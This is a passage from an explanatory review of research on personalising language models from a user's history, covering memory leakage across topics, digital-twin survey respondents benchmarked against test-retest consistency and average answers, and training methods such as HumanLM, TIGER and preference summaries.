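- A fixed set of 11 headings reduced leakage by 5.7 percentage points on average.
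- The same headings, plus up to two new ones that the sorting model could add when several memories called for it, reduced leakage by 8.8 points.
- A two-level arrangement with subheadings reduced it by 4.2 points.

The 8.8-point reduction lowered leakage from about 56% to 47%, a drop of roughly a sixth. All seven models improved with this arrangement. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest improvement that Hannoon and colleagues highlight, from 69% to 55%. Useful-memory failures also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%, so the improvement didn't come from ignoring the memories. A similarity filter reduced leakage further on the same models, to 24.4%, but raised useful-memory failures to 71.3%.

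Plain instructions reduced leakage more than the headings did. Telling the model to disregard memories in the original list unless they were clearly needed brought leakage down to 28.1%, about half the usual rate, but raised useful-memory failures to 31.6%. Adding the flexible headings to this prompt lowered leakage to 25.4% and useful-memory failures to 30.7%. Grouping memories is therefore an easy way to reduce leakage without apparently making them less useful, but most of the leakage remains.

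Grouping memories by domain probably works by making it clearer that a memory about college belongs to a different subject from a question about medicine. Hannoon and colleagues found that it worked best when memories had a clear domain and could fail when a memory fitted several. We can't be sure that the domains are responsible, since any division into short labelled blocks might help a little. Testing the same headings over randomly sorted memories would show whether it matters which memories are grouped together. Real assistants may also store hundreds of memories, and a heading with 50 items could be much less useful than one with two.

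### Why distant history helps in one test and harms in another

The four benchmarks differ a good deal in what is real, which limits how directly we can compare them.

| Benchmark | The person's history | The task | What the answer is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryCD | Real reviews | Rate real products | The person's real ratings |
| JARVIS-Bench | About half real, half synthetic | Answer a preference survey | The person's real answers |
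| LUNAR | Synthetic, guided by real logs | Answer requests modelled on real ones | A machine-written rubric |
| PersistBench | Synthetic | Answer synthetic questions | A judge's rules for appropriate use |

The results differ partly because of how each benchmark's cases were chosen. LUNAR uses relevant records that a model predicted would improve the answer, while PersistBench uses irrelevant memories that had made earlier models fail. The benefit from other domains in LUNAR and the harm in PersistBench are therefore largely by design. MemoryCD is more neutral because customers wrote its reviews for their own reasons, and the effect of other domains there ranged from clearly helpful to roughly zero.

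How closely the domains are related matters too, but a memory must also bear on the new question. Electronics reviews help with kitchen ratings because the same standards apply to both. A failed chemistry course and a question about medicine both involve chemistry, but the user's grade doesn't change the side effects. Similarity scores can't reliably tell these cases apart, which is why strict filters lose so many useful memories. For example, knowing that a user is caring for a newborn may be vital to answering a question about travel, even though the two sentences share few words.

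The same history can also help one model more than another. On JARVIS-Bench, food events alone raised accuracy on food questions by 8.9 points for GPT-5, 4.0 for GPT-5 Mini and 2.6 for GPT-5 Nano. LUNAR shows a similar pattern when the evidence comes from several domains. But a model that uses memories well can still fail to leave them out when it should. Gemini 3 Pro found nearly all the useful memories in PersistBench and still leaked in most of the leakage cases, so we shouldn't expect leakage to disappear just because models get better at combining evidence.

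Finally, some tasks call for personalisation and others don't. A rating prediction is about the person, so any clue to their standards is useful, and a weak clue does limited damage because it shifts the number only slightly. A question about side effects has much the same answer for everyone, apart from facts such as allergies or other medicines, and even a correct inference about the user's personality can make that answer worse. An assistant could therefore do very well on MemoryCD and badly on PersistBench without any inconsistency. Persona-conditioned models that stand in for a person mostly face the first kind of task, since every question they receive is about what that person would do. For them, the main danger of distant history is a wrong prediction, and PersistBench doesn't measure how often that happens.

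## Simulated survey respondents and the pull of the average answer

Companies already sell persona-conditioned models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Researchers call a model a digital twin when it uses one real person's earlier answers to predict how that person would answer a new question.

Surveys have some advantages for studying transfer. The person answers the new question too, so researchers can compare the model's answer with theirs directly, without judging how similar two texts are. Thousands of people can answer the same question, so researchers can test whether a model can tell them apart. Researchers can also ask someone the same question twice to see how predictable that person is.

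### 500 questions and a second round

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset for building and testing twins. Over three sessions, 2,058 US adults answered 500 questions. The history covers 412 questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences such as patience and attitude to risk. The other 88 are held out and form 17 tasks. Sixteen are classic experiments on errors of judgment, and the last asks people whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price. The participants answered the 88 questions again a few weeks later.

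Many of the held-out tasks are very different from anything in the history. In one, people estimate the height of the tallest redwood after seeing a high or a low number, and it is hard to see how a personality test would help predict their answers.

Accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the predicted and the real answer, as a share of the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 83.3%. Twins running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 71.7% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for random answers.

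### A person's second answer as the ceiling

The participants' second answers matched their first with 81.7% accuracy. Toubia and colleagues use this test-retest consistency as the benchmark, since we can't expect a model to predict people's answers better than they repeat them. The twins' accuracy was 88% of that benchmark.

The ratio overstates how well the twins did, because random answers already reach 72% of the benchmark. The twins closed about 56% of the gap between random answers and the participants' own consistency.

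Test-retest consistency also isn't a strict limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose someone would buy a certain juice on four occasions out of five. Two of their answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always predicted a purchase would be right 80% of the time. A model that predicted people's usual answers could therefore be more accurate than a prediction based on their own earlier answers. The twins are too far below the benchmark for this to matter yet, but a future model could score above 100% of it.

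### Nineteen new studies with the same people

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) also tested models given only a person's demographics or nothing about the person, which Toubia and colleagues had not done. Peng, Gui and colleagues invited Toubia's participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods, and 1,784 took part. Each twin received all 500 of its participant's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text. Many of the questions were new and concerned subjects outside the original survey, so this is one of the larger tests on real people of how well past answers predict answers on distant topics.

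Besides accuracy, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the people's own answers for each outcome. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in line, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
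| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

(The correlation with nothing about the person is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

The full history improved accuracy by only 0.014 over an empty persona, and its advantage over demographics could easily be due to chance. The correlation rose more clearly, so the history did help the model tell people apart. But a correlation of 0.2 is weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

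A summary of about 13,000 characters, which gave test scores and percentile ranks instead of individual answers, did about as well as the full history. Either the other 115,000 characters contained little that mattered for these questions, or the model didn't use them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1.

Correlations were higher for questions about cognitive skills, people's dealings with technology, and social matters such as conflict and helping others. They were lower for political questions and for questions with a more socially acceptable answer, which the twins tended to choose. For how much people felt a lack of control, the correlation was 0.555 with the full history and 0.105 with demographics. The history includes long questionnaires on anxiety and depression, so it was probably much more closely related to this question than to most others.

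### Why low error can hide ignoring

On the lack-of-control question, accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.892 with demographics to 0.907 with the full history, although the correlation rose fivefold. In an invented example of how this can happen, five people rate how much they enjoy cooking from 1 to 7, and two models predict their answers.

| Person | Real answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
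| Ana | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Eva | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Average error | | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Correlation | | 0 | 1 |

Model A uses none of the histories and predicts the population average for everyone, yet its error is less than half that of model B, which ranks everyone correctly by how much they like cooking. (The correlation of a constant prediction is strictly undefined, but researchers usually count it as 0.) Subtracting one point from each of model B's predictions would make them perfect, but no such correction could help model A.

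Most people are fairly close to the average on most questions, so a model can have a low average error and still fail in the same way that produced generic research proposals. Whether this failure matters depends on what the model is used for. Model A is fine for estimating how much people in general enjoy cooking, but useless as a stand-in for Eva.

Simulated respondents can reproduce a known experimental result without capturing how individuals differ. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reanalysed 12 of the experiments in Twin-2K-500. In the framing experiment, people favour a risky option more when the wording emphasises losses instead of gains. The digital twins reproduced this effect at roughly the right size (0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 for the real participants). But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation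 between the twins' answers and the participants' answers was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

Wang and colleagues also calculate that combining twins' predictions with real answers to estimate an average can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most the square of the correlation. At the new studies' correlation of 0.197, that would be about 4%, roughly the benefit of recruiting 4% more people.

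### Twins against other people's average answer

Model A is easy to build for any question that other people have already answered. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared it with published twins on four datasets, using the other participants' average answer as the prediction for each person. The accuracies below are percentages, and the scoring differs between rows.

| Dataset | Twins | Others' average answer |
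|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| A US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The average answer was a more accurate predictor than the twins in every comparison. On Twin-2K-500 it achieved 92.6% of test-retest accuracy, against 89.0% for the twins. The comparison favors the average a little, because the average answer to a new question isn't known until people have answered it. The model had to estimate it, and in the new studies the twins' average prediction for a question was typically 8.6 points off on a 100-point scale. The twins are therefore pulled towards the model's estimate of an average person, which differs slightly from the real average.

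To test how well the twins predicted differences between individuals, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average answer and analyzed how far people deviated from it. The twins' predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variance in these deviations, depending on the dataset. In the 19 new studies, the share was 0.1% with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics alone and 4.4% with the full history. It fell to almost nothing when the researchers swapped the predictions among participants, so the predictions did contain a small amount of information specific to each person.

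Human inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. From the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61.2% of the variance in deviations is stable over a few weeks. Only 6.4 percentage points of this reflect a general tendency to give high or low answers. The other 54.8 points reflect individual reactions to specific questions, and the twins captured about a tenth of those.

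The twins may predict poorly because the models fail to use the history or because the history lacks the information. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard method for predicting from many variables at once, to the same survey records. It explained 15.4% of the variance on Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3% for the twins. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Still, the result suggests that the records contain information the twins didn't use. It also suggests that much of the stable 61% may not be in the records, although a better method than linear regression might find more.

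Predictions can become more varied without becoming more personal. In the new studies, ordinary twins' answers varied only 63% as much as real people's. Fine-tuning a model on the participants' earlier answers raised this to 93%, but the tuned model captured less than half as much of people's reactions to particular questions as the untuned one.

### Personality scores from Facebook posts

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found a similar pull toward the average answer when the history was Facebook posts. The study gave four models the posts of 125 users and had them complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user would. The models were GPT-4 and three small open ones, all now old. The study compared their predictions with scores drawn at random from a large population sample and with the answers the models gave without any posts.

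With the posts, GPT-4's average error on openness, a trait related to curiosity and imagination, was 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5. Random draws had an error of 0.68. This looks like personalisation, but two of the small models had an error of 0.47 without reading any posts. (Random draws are also easy to beat, because their own randomness adds to the error.)

GPT-4's error grew as users' real openness scores fell, from about 0.2 for the most open quarter to 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median user scored 4.25, so a model that rates everyone as fairly open will do well on average and badly on the people who differ most from the rest.

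The posts helped in some cases. Llama 3.1's error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68 with the posts. But another small model had an error of 0.57 on the same trait without them, so the posts may only have corrected Llama's odd default. The most convincing case was GPT-4's predictions of agreeableness, which the posts improved even for users at the low end. Many other predictions stayed close to population norms or to the model's default answers, and longer texts did not reliably reduce the error.

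### Better results when the history is close to the question

Twins do much better on some questions than on others, even with the same people and the same model. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis of Twin-2K-500, the twins' predictions of people's specific reactions explained 13.4% of the variance in deviations on ten questions about support for particular policies, but 0.4% on 29 questions outside the policy task. People's answers were about equally stable in both sets of questions, so the difference isn't due to noise. The history includes party and ideology, which are closely related to policy views, but much less that is relevant to the other questions.

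Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political questions, which seems to contradict this. The results may differ because the studies asked different kinds of questions. Party and ideology predict fairly well whether someone supports a carbon tax, but they are poor predictors of what someone thinks of people who donate to both parties, one of the topics in the new studies.

The best-known favourable evidence also comes from questions close to the person's history. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. Digital twins of the participants then predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. According to Wang and colleagues, twins with both interviews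 and survey answers predicted participants' answers 86% as accurately as participants reproduced their own when retested, a result that did much to raise expectations for digital twins.

The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, and gets better results. Twins given interviews and other survey answers chose exactly the right option 72.8% of the time. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the ratio of twin accuracy to participant consistency is now about 92%. The most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time, and twins given only demographics were right 60.4% of the time. Twins with the full history therefore beat the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points.

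A stronger model can't be the whole explanation, since Opus 5.5 with only demographics was barely better than always choosing the most common answer. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, also reached 69.0% with the full history. How closely the history related to the test questions probably mattered more. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped substantially with the test questions, but the twins still had the person's answers to other parts of the same survey and an interview on similar topics.

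The same history, which helped predict participants' opinions, did not improve predictions of how they would share or risk real money in five economic games. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, obtained even higher correlations from a large German household survey. They gave three open models up to 766 of a person's answers and tested the models on 183 other questions. The best correlation was 0.590, three times the average in the new studies by Peng and colleagues. In one configuration, the full history raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over an empty persona, compared with 1.4 for Peng and colleagues. More history helped most on the questions that a model with no history answered worst, where knowing the person should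 matter.

However, Kinzinger and Hartmann chose the test questions at random from the same ten areas of life as the history, such as health, work and housing, so many were closely related to questions in the prompt. Kinzinger and Hartmann attribute the high correlation to the survey containing more useful information about individuals, but the random split is probably a large part of the reason. It also makes this an in-domain result.

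They also found that raw answers gave higher accuracy than a written summary in every comparison with the full history. Their summaries lost detail. For example, one reduced "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options for a statement about getting annoyed, to "does not react annoyed". Peng and colleagues kept numerical scores in their summary, which may be why it lost so little.

### New people and new products at the same time

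A twin could appear to transfer because the system had already learned about the test questions or the test people. In the shopping task of Twin-2K-500, for example, it could have learned which products sell well or who buys a lot. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, ruled out both by developing their method on 20 people and 20 products, then testing it on 30 other people and the 20 remaining products.

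A language model first reads the shopping questions and proposes traits that might matter. The method then searches each person's survey history for evidence of those traits, and keeps a trait only if the evidence improves predictions for the first 20 people. It kept two of six traits, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, which together draw on just seven survey questions. A written rule sets when each trait should affect the prediction. Brand taste, for example, matters only if the product is clearly mainstream or clearly unusual.

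Replacing the whole survey transcript with this short profile and its rule raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, from 57.3% to 62.3% against people's first answers and from 55.8% to 62.6% against their second. Larger models given the full transcript did not detectably beat the small model with the profile. The seven questions were more useful to the small model than the whole transcript, probably because it no longer had to pick out the relevant answers.

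The result is modest for a yes-or-no choice, given that people repeated their own answer 85% of the time. Some of the gain may come from rules about products that apply to any shopper. Running the same rules with another person's seven answers would show how much of the gain depends on the individual. Deng and colleagues warn that their evidence supports transfer to new people and products within the shopping task, but not to other survey subjects or question formats.

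The same group then tried a more general profile on all 17 tasks. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), Ye, Deng and Candogan had a language model sort each history into the person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value. For 100 people, this profile beat the raw transcript by 1.27 percentage points on GPT-5.4-nano and 1.19 on the somewhat larger GPT-5.4-mini. On nano, it also beat an unstructured profile of the same length by 1.05 points, so shortening the history can't explain the whole gain there.

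Most of the improvement came from the part on values, which covers budgets and attitudes to spending. Most of it was also in the shopping task, which supplies 40 of the 120 scored answers. When Ye and colleagues weighted all 17 tasks equally, the advantage over the raw transcript remained on only one of the two models. Adding the part on values to the other two parts raised shopping accuracy by about 3 points, but lowered accuracy by 7 and 11 points on a sunk-cost task, which tests whether people let money already spent affect a new decision.

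## Attempts to make a person's history transfer

Ye and colleagues rearranged each person's survey answers before giving them to the model, which is a mild intervention. Stronger interventions revise the model's output in stages or train the model on the person's records. Gu and colleagues tried four methods on the researcher benchmark, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B.

### Four methods on the researcher benchmark

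The simplest method puts personality traits in the prompt. GPT-5.1 reads the introductions of two of the researcher's older papers and scores the researcher from 1 to 5 on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). It also looks at how the researcher frames problems and builds arguments, but its instructions forbid mentioning any research field or algorithm. The description could include our researcher's liking for careful tests but could not mention adversarial fine-tuning.

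The guided rewrite takes the draft that a model writes with these traits and revises it in three stages, described below.

The other two methods change the model's weights. One trains a separate adapter for each researcher on their older papers. Each researcher has about 19 papers, and the newest cluster is reserved for the test, which leaves perhaps ten for training. At test time this model receives only the background passage, so any information about the researcher has to come from the adapter. The other method trains one shared adapter on all the researchers' older papers and puts a written profile of the researcher before each example so that the model can distinguish between them.

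In the table, the first number is similarity to the real paper and the second is the average of the five cognitive scores.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.22 / 3.09 | 3.41 / 3.52 |
| Own distant-domain history | 3.13 / 3.12 | 3.33 / 3.56 |
| Personality traits | 3.21 / 3.21 | 3.42 / 3.64 |
| Guided rewrite | 3.24 / 3.33 | 3.64 / 3.97 |
| One adapter per researcher | 3.21 / 3.16 | 3.43 / 3.55 |
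| Shared adapter with profiles | 3.03 / 2.98 | 2.99 / 2.87 |
| Own in-domain history | 3.44 / 3.58 | 3.59 / 4.03 |

Compared with distant history, every method except the shared adapter raised similarity on both models. But the personality traits and the individual adapters only brought the models back to within 0.02 of their scores with no history. With an individual adapter, *ConjNLI* is no longer in the prompt to distract the model, but the model doesn't seem to have learned much from training on it either.

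Giving the models a researcher's personality traits raised the average cognitive score by about 0.12 over no history on both models. This small gain may not depend on whose traits are used. Published introductions probably make most researchers look open-minded and conscientious, and a prompt that encourages rigorous validation would suit nearly all of them. Giving the model another researcher's trait scores would test this.

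The shared adapter had the most uneven results. Single-word overlap with the real passages rose from 24.1 to 28.0 on Llama and from 22.1 to 27.2 on Qwen, higher than when the models received the paper's real motivation. But similarity fell on both models, as did nine of the ten cognitive scores, all except the taboo score on Llama.

Gu and colleagues suggest that training on many people averages away what is specific to each. That can't be the whole explanation, because the shared adapter scored 0.2 to 0.4 lower on similarity than a model with no history, which has no individual traits to lose. The training may also have taught the model to write text that reads like an extract from an introduction. A short passage with a single plan shares more words with the original, but gives a judge less to credit if the plan is wrong.

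### How the guided rewrite works

Of the four methods, only the guided rewrite produced a clear gain. On Qwen-3, similarity rose from 3.33 with distant history to 3.64, slightly above the 3.59 it reached with in-domain history. If that gain came from knowledge of the researcher, it would be the best evidence so far that a better method can overcome a change of topic.

In the first stage, the model compares its draft with what is known of the scholar's research and writes one or two search queries about the scholar's methods. In the second, it receives the retrieved passages and works them into the draft. Its instructions are to replace general terms such as "deep learning" with specific techniques from the passages, and to follow the passages wherever they conflict with the draft. In the third, it rewrites the result as the named scholar, following a profile of the scholar's premises, strategy,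 logic, keywords and taboos.

The second stage calls for the behaviour that human raters had counted as imitation. For our researcher, it could easily add adversarial fine-tuning to a plan about teaching, even though the personality step had kept it out.

The third stage has a different problem, because its five headings are the five dimensions that the judge scores. The model must replace generic terms with the scholar's habitual ones and remove or criticise whatever the scholar avoids, and the judge then gives marks for both. The profile used for rewriting comes from the older papers and the judge's starts from the test paper, so the two aren't identical. Still, the rise in Qwen's cognitive average from 3.56 to 3.97 partly reflects rewriting instructions that match the judge's criteria.

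The keyword score rose least of the five, which counts against the simplest version of this objection because vocabulary is the easiest to fake. On Qwen it rose by 0.23, compared with 0.38 to 0.52 for the other four. The pattern is the same on Llama.

The similarity score is better evidence, because the judge compares the proposal only with the real paper and has no profile of the researcher. The rewrite can't raise this score just by following the profile's headings, so the gain may not be wholly circular. But Qwen already scored 3.41 with no history, and measured against that baseline the gain is only 0.23. On Llama it is 0.02. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to Qwen's greater underlying ability.

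Even the 0.23 might have little to do with the person. The rewrite gives the model several chances to improve its proposal, which could help for any researcher. It also reveals the researcher's name, which the standard prompt leaves out. Because the benchmark favours highly cited papers, the name could help a model recall the paper it is supposed to predict.

Gu and colleagues didn't test any of the four methods with another researcher's information. For the guided rewrite, this test would keep all three stages but use the name, profile and papers of someone who works on similar topics. If similarity still reached 3.64, the extra revision would explain the gain. Nobody has checked whether the rewritten proposals contain less copied material or just integrate it better, so human ratings would also help.

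### Training on something more abstract than past outputs

A model trained to reproduce a person's old papers learns their vocabulary along with any deeper patterns, and the training provides no signal about which of the two to apply to a new topic. Several groups have therefore changed what the model learns from.

*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write summaries of people's preferences that other models can use. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for matching a person's views and feelings instead of their wording. *TIGER*, whose preference ratings appeared earlier, and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both learn a researcher's taste from judgments between ideas.

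All four aim for something that should apply more widely than a past output. Their main tests differ in what was new:

| Method | People in the test | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Preference summaries | 1,000 matched pairs of users | The domain, but also the person |
| HumanLM | Users from a pool of 26,000, plus 111 people in a live study | Later posts, or new people |
| *TIGER* | Two PhD researchers | Research requests |
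| Hindsight distillation | Seven quantum researchers | Pairs of proposals |

None of these tests followed the same person from one domain to another.

### Preference summaries that move between tasks

AlignXplore+, a model trained by Liu and colleagues, reads a record of someone's choices and writes a summary of what they seem to like. A second model sees only the summary and predicts the person's next choice. In principle, one service could use a summary made by another. For example, a news site could use what a chatbot has learned about the person.

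Training starts with about 540,000 example summaries, based on book purchases, news clicks and preferences between replies in conversation. To make each example, the researchers give a larger model the early part of a person's history and a later choice the person faced, but not what they chose. The larger model writes down the preferences that seem relevant, and the researchers discard the text if it leads to a wrong prediction. The larger model then merges the remaining texts into one summary, which must predict at least 80% of the choices used to check it.

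Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns from a score, then improves the summaries further. The score is the probability that the reader assigns to what the person really chose:

reward = P(chosen option preferred to rejected option | summary, context)

An early summary also earns credit for the accuracy of later summaries that build on it. This discourages the model from writing summaries that fit only the next choice.

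Across nine benchmarks, AlignXplore+ averaged 75.1%, against 72.1% for the same base model without this training. Six of the benchmarks come from datasets it hadn't trained on, but in those tests each person's history and next choice came from the same dataset. The summaries sometimes lost useful detail. On film choices, the reader was right 75.8% of the time with the summary and 88.6% with the raw viewing history.

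In the test across domains, the reader used AlignXplore+'s summaries of conversational preferences to pick the right news article 74.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. With summaries by the untrained base model, it was right 57.9% of the time. In the other direction, from news to conversation, accuracy with AlignXplore+'s summaries was only 51.1%. Liu and colleagues think this is because news clicks reveal less about a person than feedback on replies does.

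However, the two datasets contain different people. To simulate one person with two kinds of history, Liu and colleagues turned each history into a vector and found the 1,000 pairs of news readers and conversation users whose histories were most similar. They then swapped the choices the model had to predict between the two people in each pair. The 74.9% therefore measures how well a stranger's conversations predict someone's news reading when the two people have similar interests.

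That makes it a result about topic. It resembles a matched control, but there was no run on the person's own conversations to compare it with. On the ordinary news test, summaries of people's own news history scored 71.4%. The test cases differ, so we can't conclude that strangers' histories work better, but the high score didn't depend on the history and the choice coming from the same person.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could only simulate transfer, by combining existing datasets. But they show convincingly that the summaries work with different reader models. With GPT-OSS-20B as the reader instead of Qwen3-8B, AlignXplore+ still beat its untrained base model on both recommendations and replies. This is useful for anyone who wants to change models without losing a user's profile, but it doesn't show whether the profile works in another part of that user's life.

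### Rewarding states of mind instead of wording

Someone who thinks a policy is a mistake might write "bad idea" one day and a sarcastic "well, what a promising start" the next. A model trained to reproduce the exact words treats these as very different comments, although the opinion is the same. It may also learn which emojis the person uses before it learns their opinions.

Wu and colleagues designed HumanLM to avoid this. The model has to describe six dimensions of the person's likely reaction: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style. A judge model scores each description for consistency with what the person actually wrote. HumanLM also writes full responses, which the judge scores separately.

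The separate scores help because one comment can combine several reactions, such as sympathy for wildfire victims, opposition to a policy and a taste for sarcasm. If a model gets one of the three right, a single score for the whole comment doesn't show which one. In training, the judge also compares several attempts side by side, because a vague description such as "direct" can look perfect without a more precise one for comparison.

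The training and test data come from about 26,000 people, who wrote news comments, book reviews, opinions on personal disputes, political comments, chatbot messages and work emails. A language model wrote a profile of each person from up to 20 of their earliest responses, except for the chatbot users, whom the data doesn't identify reliably. For most of the datasets, the test uses responses to later posts that the model hadn't seen. The same people appear in the training data, and someone whose history consists of political comments is tested on more political comments.

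HumanLM had the highest score on all six datasets, beating the best alternative on each by an average of 16.3%. Its average score was 13.2 out of 100, compared with 9.5 for the untrained model. The scoring is strict, since the judge looks for the main points of the real response and deducts marks for points the person didn't make. Even so, HumanLM usually missed most of what people said.

Training on people's exact words lowered the average to 6.5, below the untrained model. Wu and colleagues found that the trained model's responses copied people's tone well but often took the opposite side. The shared adapter in the researcher benchmark failed similarly, using more of the right words but getting less of the content right.

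It is less clear that HumanLM learned about individuals. A model can improve by learning how people on a given site usually react, and HumanLM also came first on the chatbot messages, where it had no profile. Wu and colleagues didn't test it with another user's profile, so we can't tell how much of its improvement came from learning about individuals and how much from learning how people usually react.

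In HumanLM's live study, 111 new people answered a few questions about their values and way of communicating, and their answers were made into profiles. Each person then replied to a post about a personal dispute and rated how similar three simulated replies were to their own. HumanLM's reply got the highest rating in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model and 27.9% for a model trained only on scores for whole responses. Chance would be about 33%. The posts came from the same Reddit forum as some of the training data, so the study shows that the method works for new people but doesn't test it on new subjects.

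The six dimensions should also differ in how well they carry over to new topics. "Disagrees with this policy" is more abstract than a sentence, but it is still a reaction to one post. A value such as honesty could apply to both a family dispute and a book review. Since each dataset covers different people, the experiment can't show whether the values HumanLM infers for a person on one topic would also fit that person on another.

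### Learning taste from ratings of ideas

A researcher's papers show what they chose to do, but seldom what they considered and turned down. Asking the researcher to compare ideas shows both which ideas they favor and which they reject. It also makes copying less of a problem, because a rating of someone else's idea doesn't give the model a method from the researcher's past work to copy.

In *TIGER*, Gu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the researcher benchmark) took the models they had trained on each researcher's ratings and used them to train an idea generator for that researcher, starting from Qwen3-8B:

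reward = predicted rating − penalties for poor quality − penalties for bad format or excessive length

A separate model first rewrites each idea in neutral language, so that the generator can't get a high predicted rating through promotional wording. The quality penalties apply to invented claims about earlier work, lack of novelty, impractical plans, low significance and incoherence.

The group used 324 research requests to train the generator and 76 others to test it. Two PhD researchers each compared 30 pairs of ideas, one from the generator tailored to them and one from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One researcher preferred the tailored idea in 19 pairs and the other in 17. The combined total is 36 of 60, and choosing at random would give a total at least that high about 8% of the time.

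A preference for *TIGER*'s ideas could also mean that they were better for anyone, not tailored to the researcher. To test for tailoring, a researcher would have to compare ideas from their own generator with ideas from one trained for somebody else. *TIGER* reports this comparison only for language models standing in for researchers. Each of the three models preferred its own generator, and the generators trained for the others won between 3% and 37% of comparisons. This shows that the method can capture differences between models' preferences, but those may be more consistent and easier to learn than a person's.

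Further tests with one of these models suggest that general quality mattered more than taste. The full system beat a version without the quality penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons and a version without the predicted ratings in 51 of 76.

The test requests were new but came from the same mix as the training requests, so *TIGER* didn't test a change of domain. The requests cover ten broad areas, including computing, life sciences, economics and education, so a model could be trained on a researcher's ratings in nine areas and tested on the tenth without collecting new ratings.

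### Learning taste from 15 comparisons

Fan and colleagues separate the assessment of an idea from how much a particular researcher cares about each aspect of it. Their system scores every proposal on generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for everyone. What differs between people is how they turn the scores into a preference:

U = w · x + Σ α_r φ_r

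Here x is the difference between two proposals' scores on the six criteria, and w holds the researcher's weight for each criterion. If U is positive, the system predicts that the researcher prefers the first proposal. In an invented example, the first proposal is 2 points more novel than the second but 1 point less general. A researcher with weights of 1.5 for novelty and 0.5 for generality gets U = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and prefers the first. A researcher with those weights swapped gets U = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and prefers the second.

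The remaining terms are conditional rules, for preferences that fixed weights can't express. For example, a researcher might value novelty in general but distrust it in a proposal with no clear way to test the idea. Each rule r has a strength α_r, and φ_r is the difference in how strongly the rule applies to the two proposals.

The system can't learn all this from so few comparisons per person, so it starts with weights and rules for researchers in general, which it learns using a teacher model and a student model. The teacher has access to what happened after a proposal, such as later papers, citations and reviews, while the student has only what was available at the time. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher uses the later evidence to identify the cause.

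For example, the teacher might find that a high novelty score rested on claims the proposal never supported, and revise the written scoring guide to require evidence. A screening step rejects any revision that reveals an outcome. The system keeps a revision only if it passes a test on held-out cases, and it never changes the underlying model's weights.

The system then adjusts the general weights to fit each researcher's comparisons. It adds a personal rule only if the rule improves predictions of comparisons left out of the fitting, without making any correct prediction wrong.

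In the main experiment, seven researchers in quantum algorithms made 15 comparisons each. Fan and colleagues report that the system captured sharply different tastes, including cases where researchers disagreed about which of the same two proposals was better. Personal rules captured some of these disagreements that changing the weights alone missed. In a separate interactive study, the personalised rankings were also better at surfacing proposals that users went on to inspect, refine or pursue. The main experiment is promising but small, with 105 comparisons in total.

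Of the methods here, this one has the clearest reason to transfer. A weight on generality can apply to a proposal about teaching as easily as to one about conjunctions, whereas a criterion like "uses adversarial fine-tuning" can't. But researchers may not apply the same weights in every field. Someone might want novelty in a field they know well, but solid, modest work in one they have just entered. Algorithmic complexity also means little in some fields.

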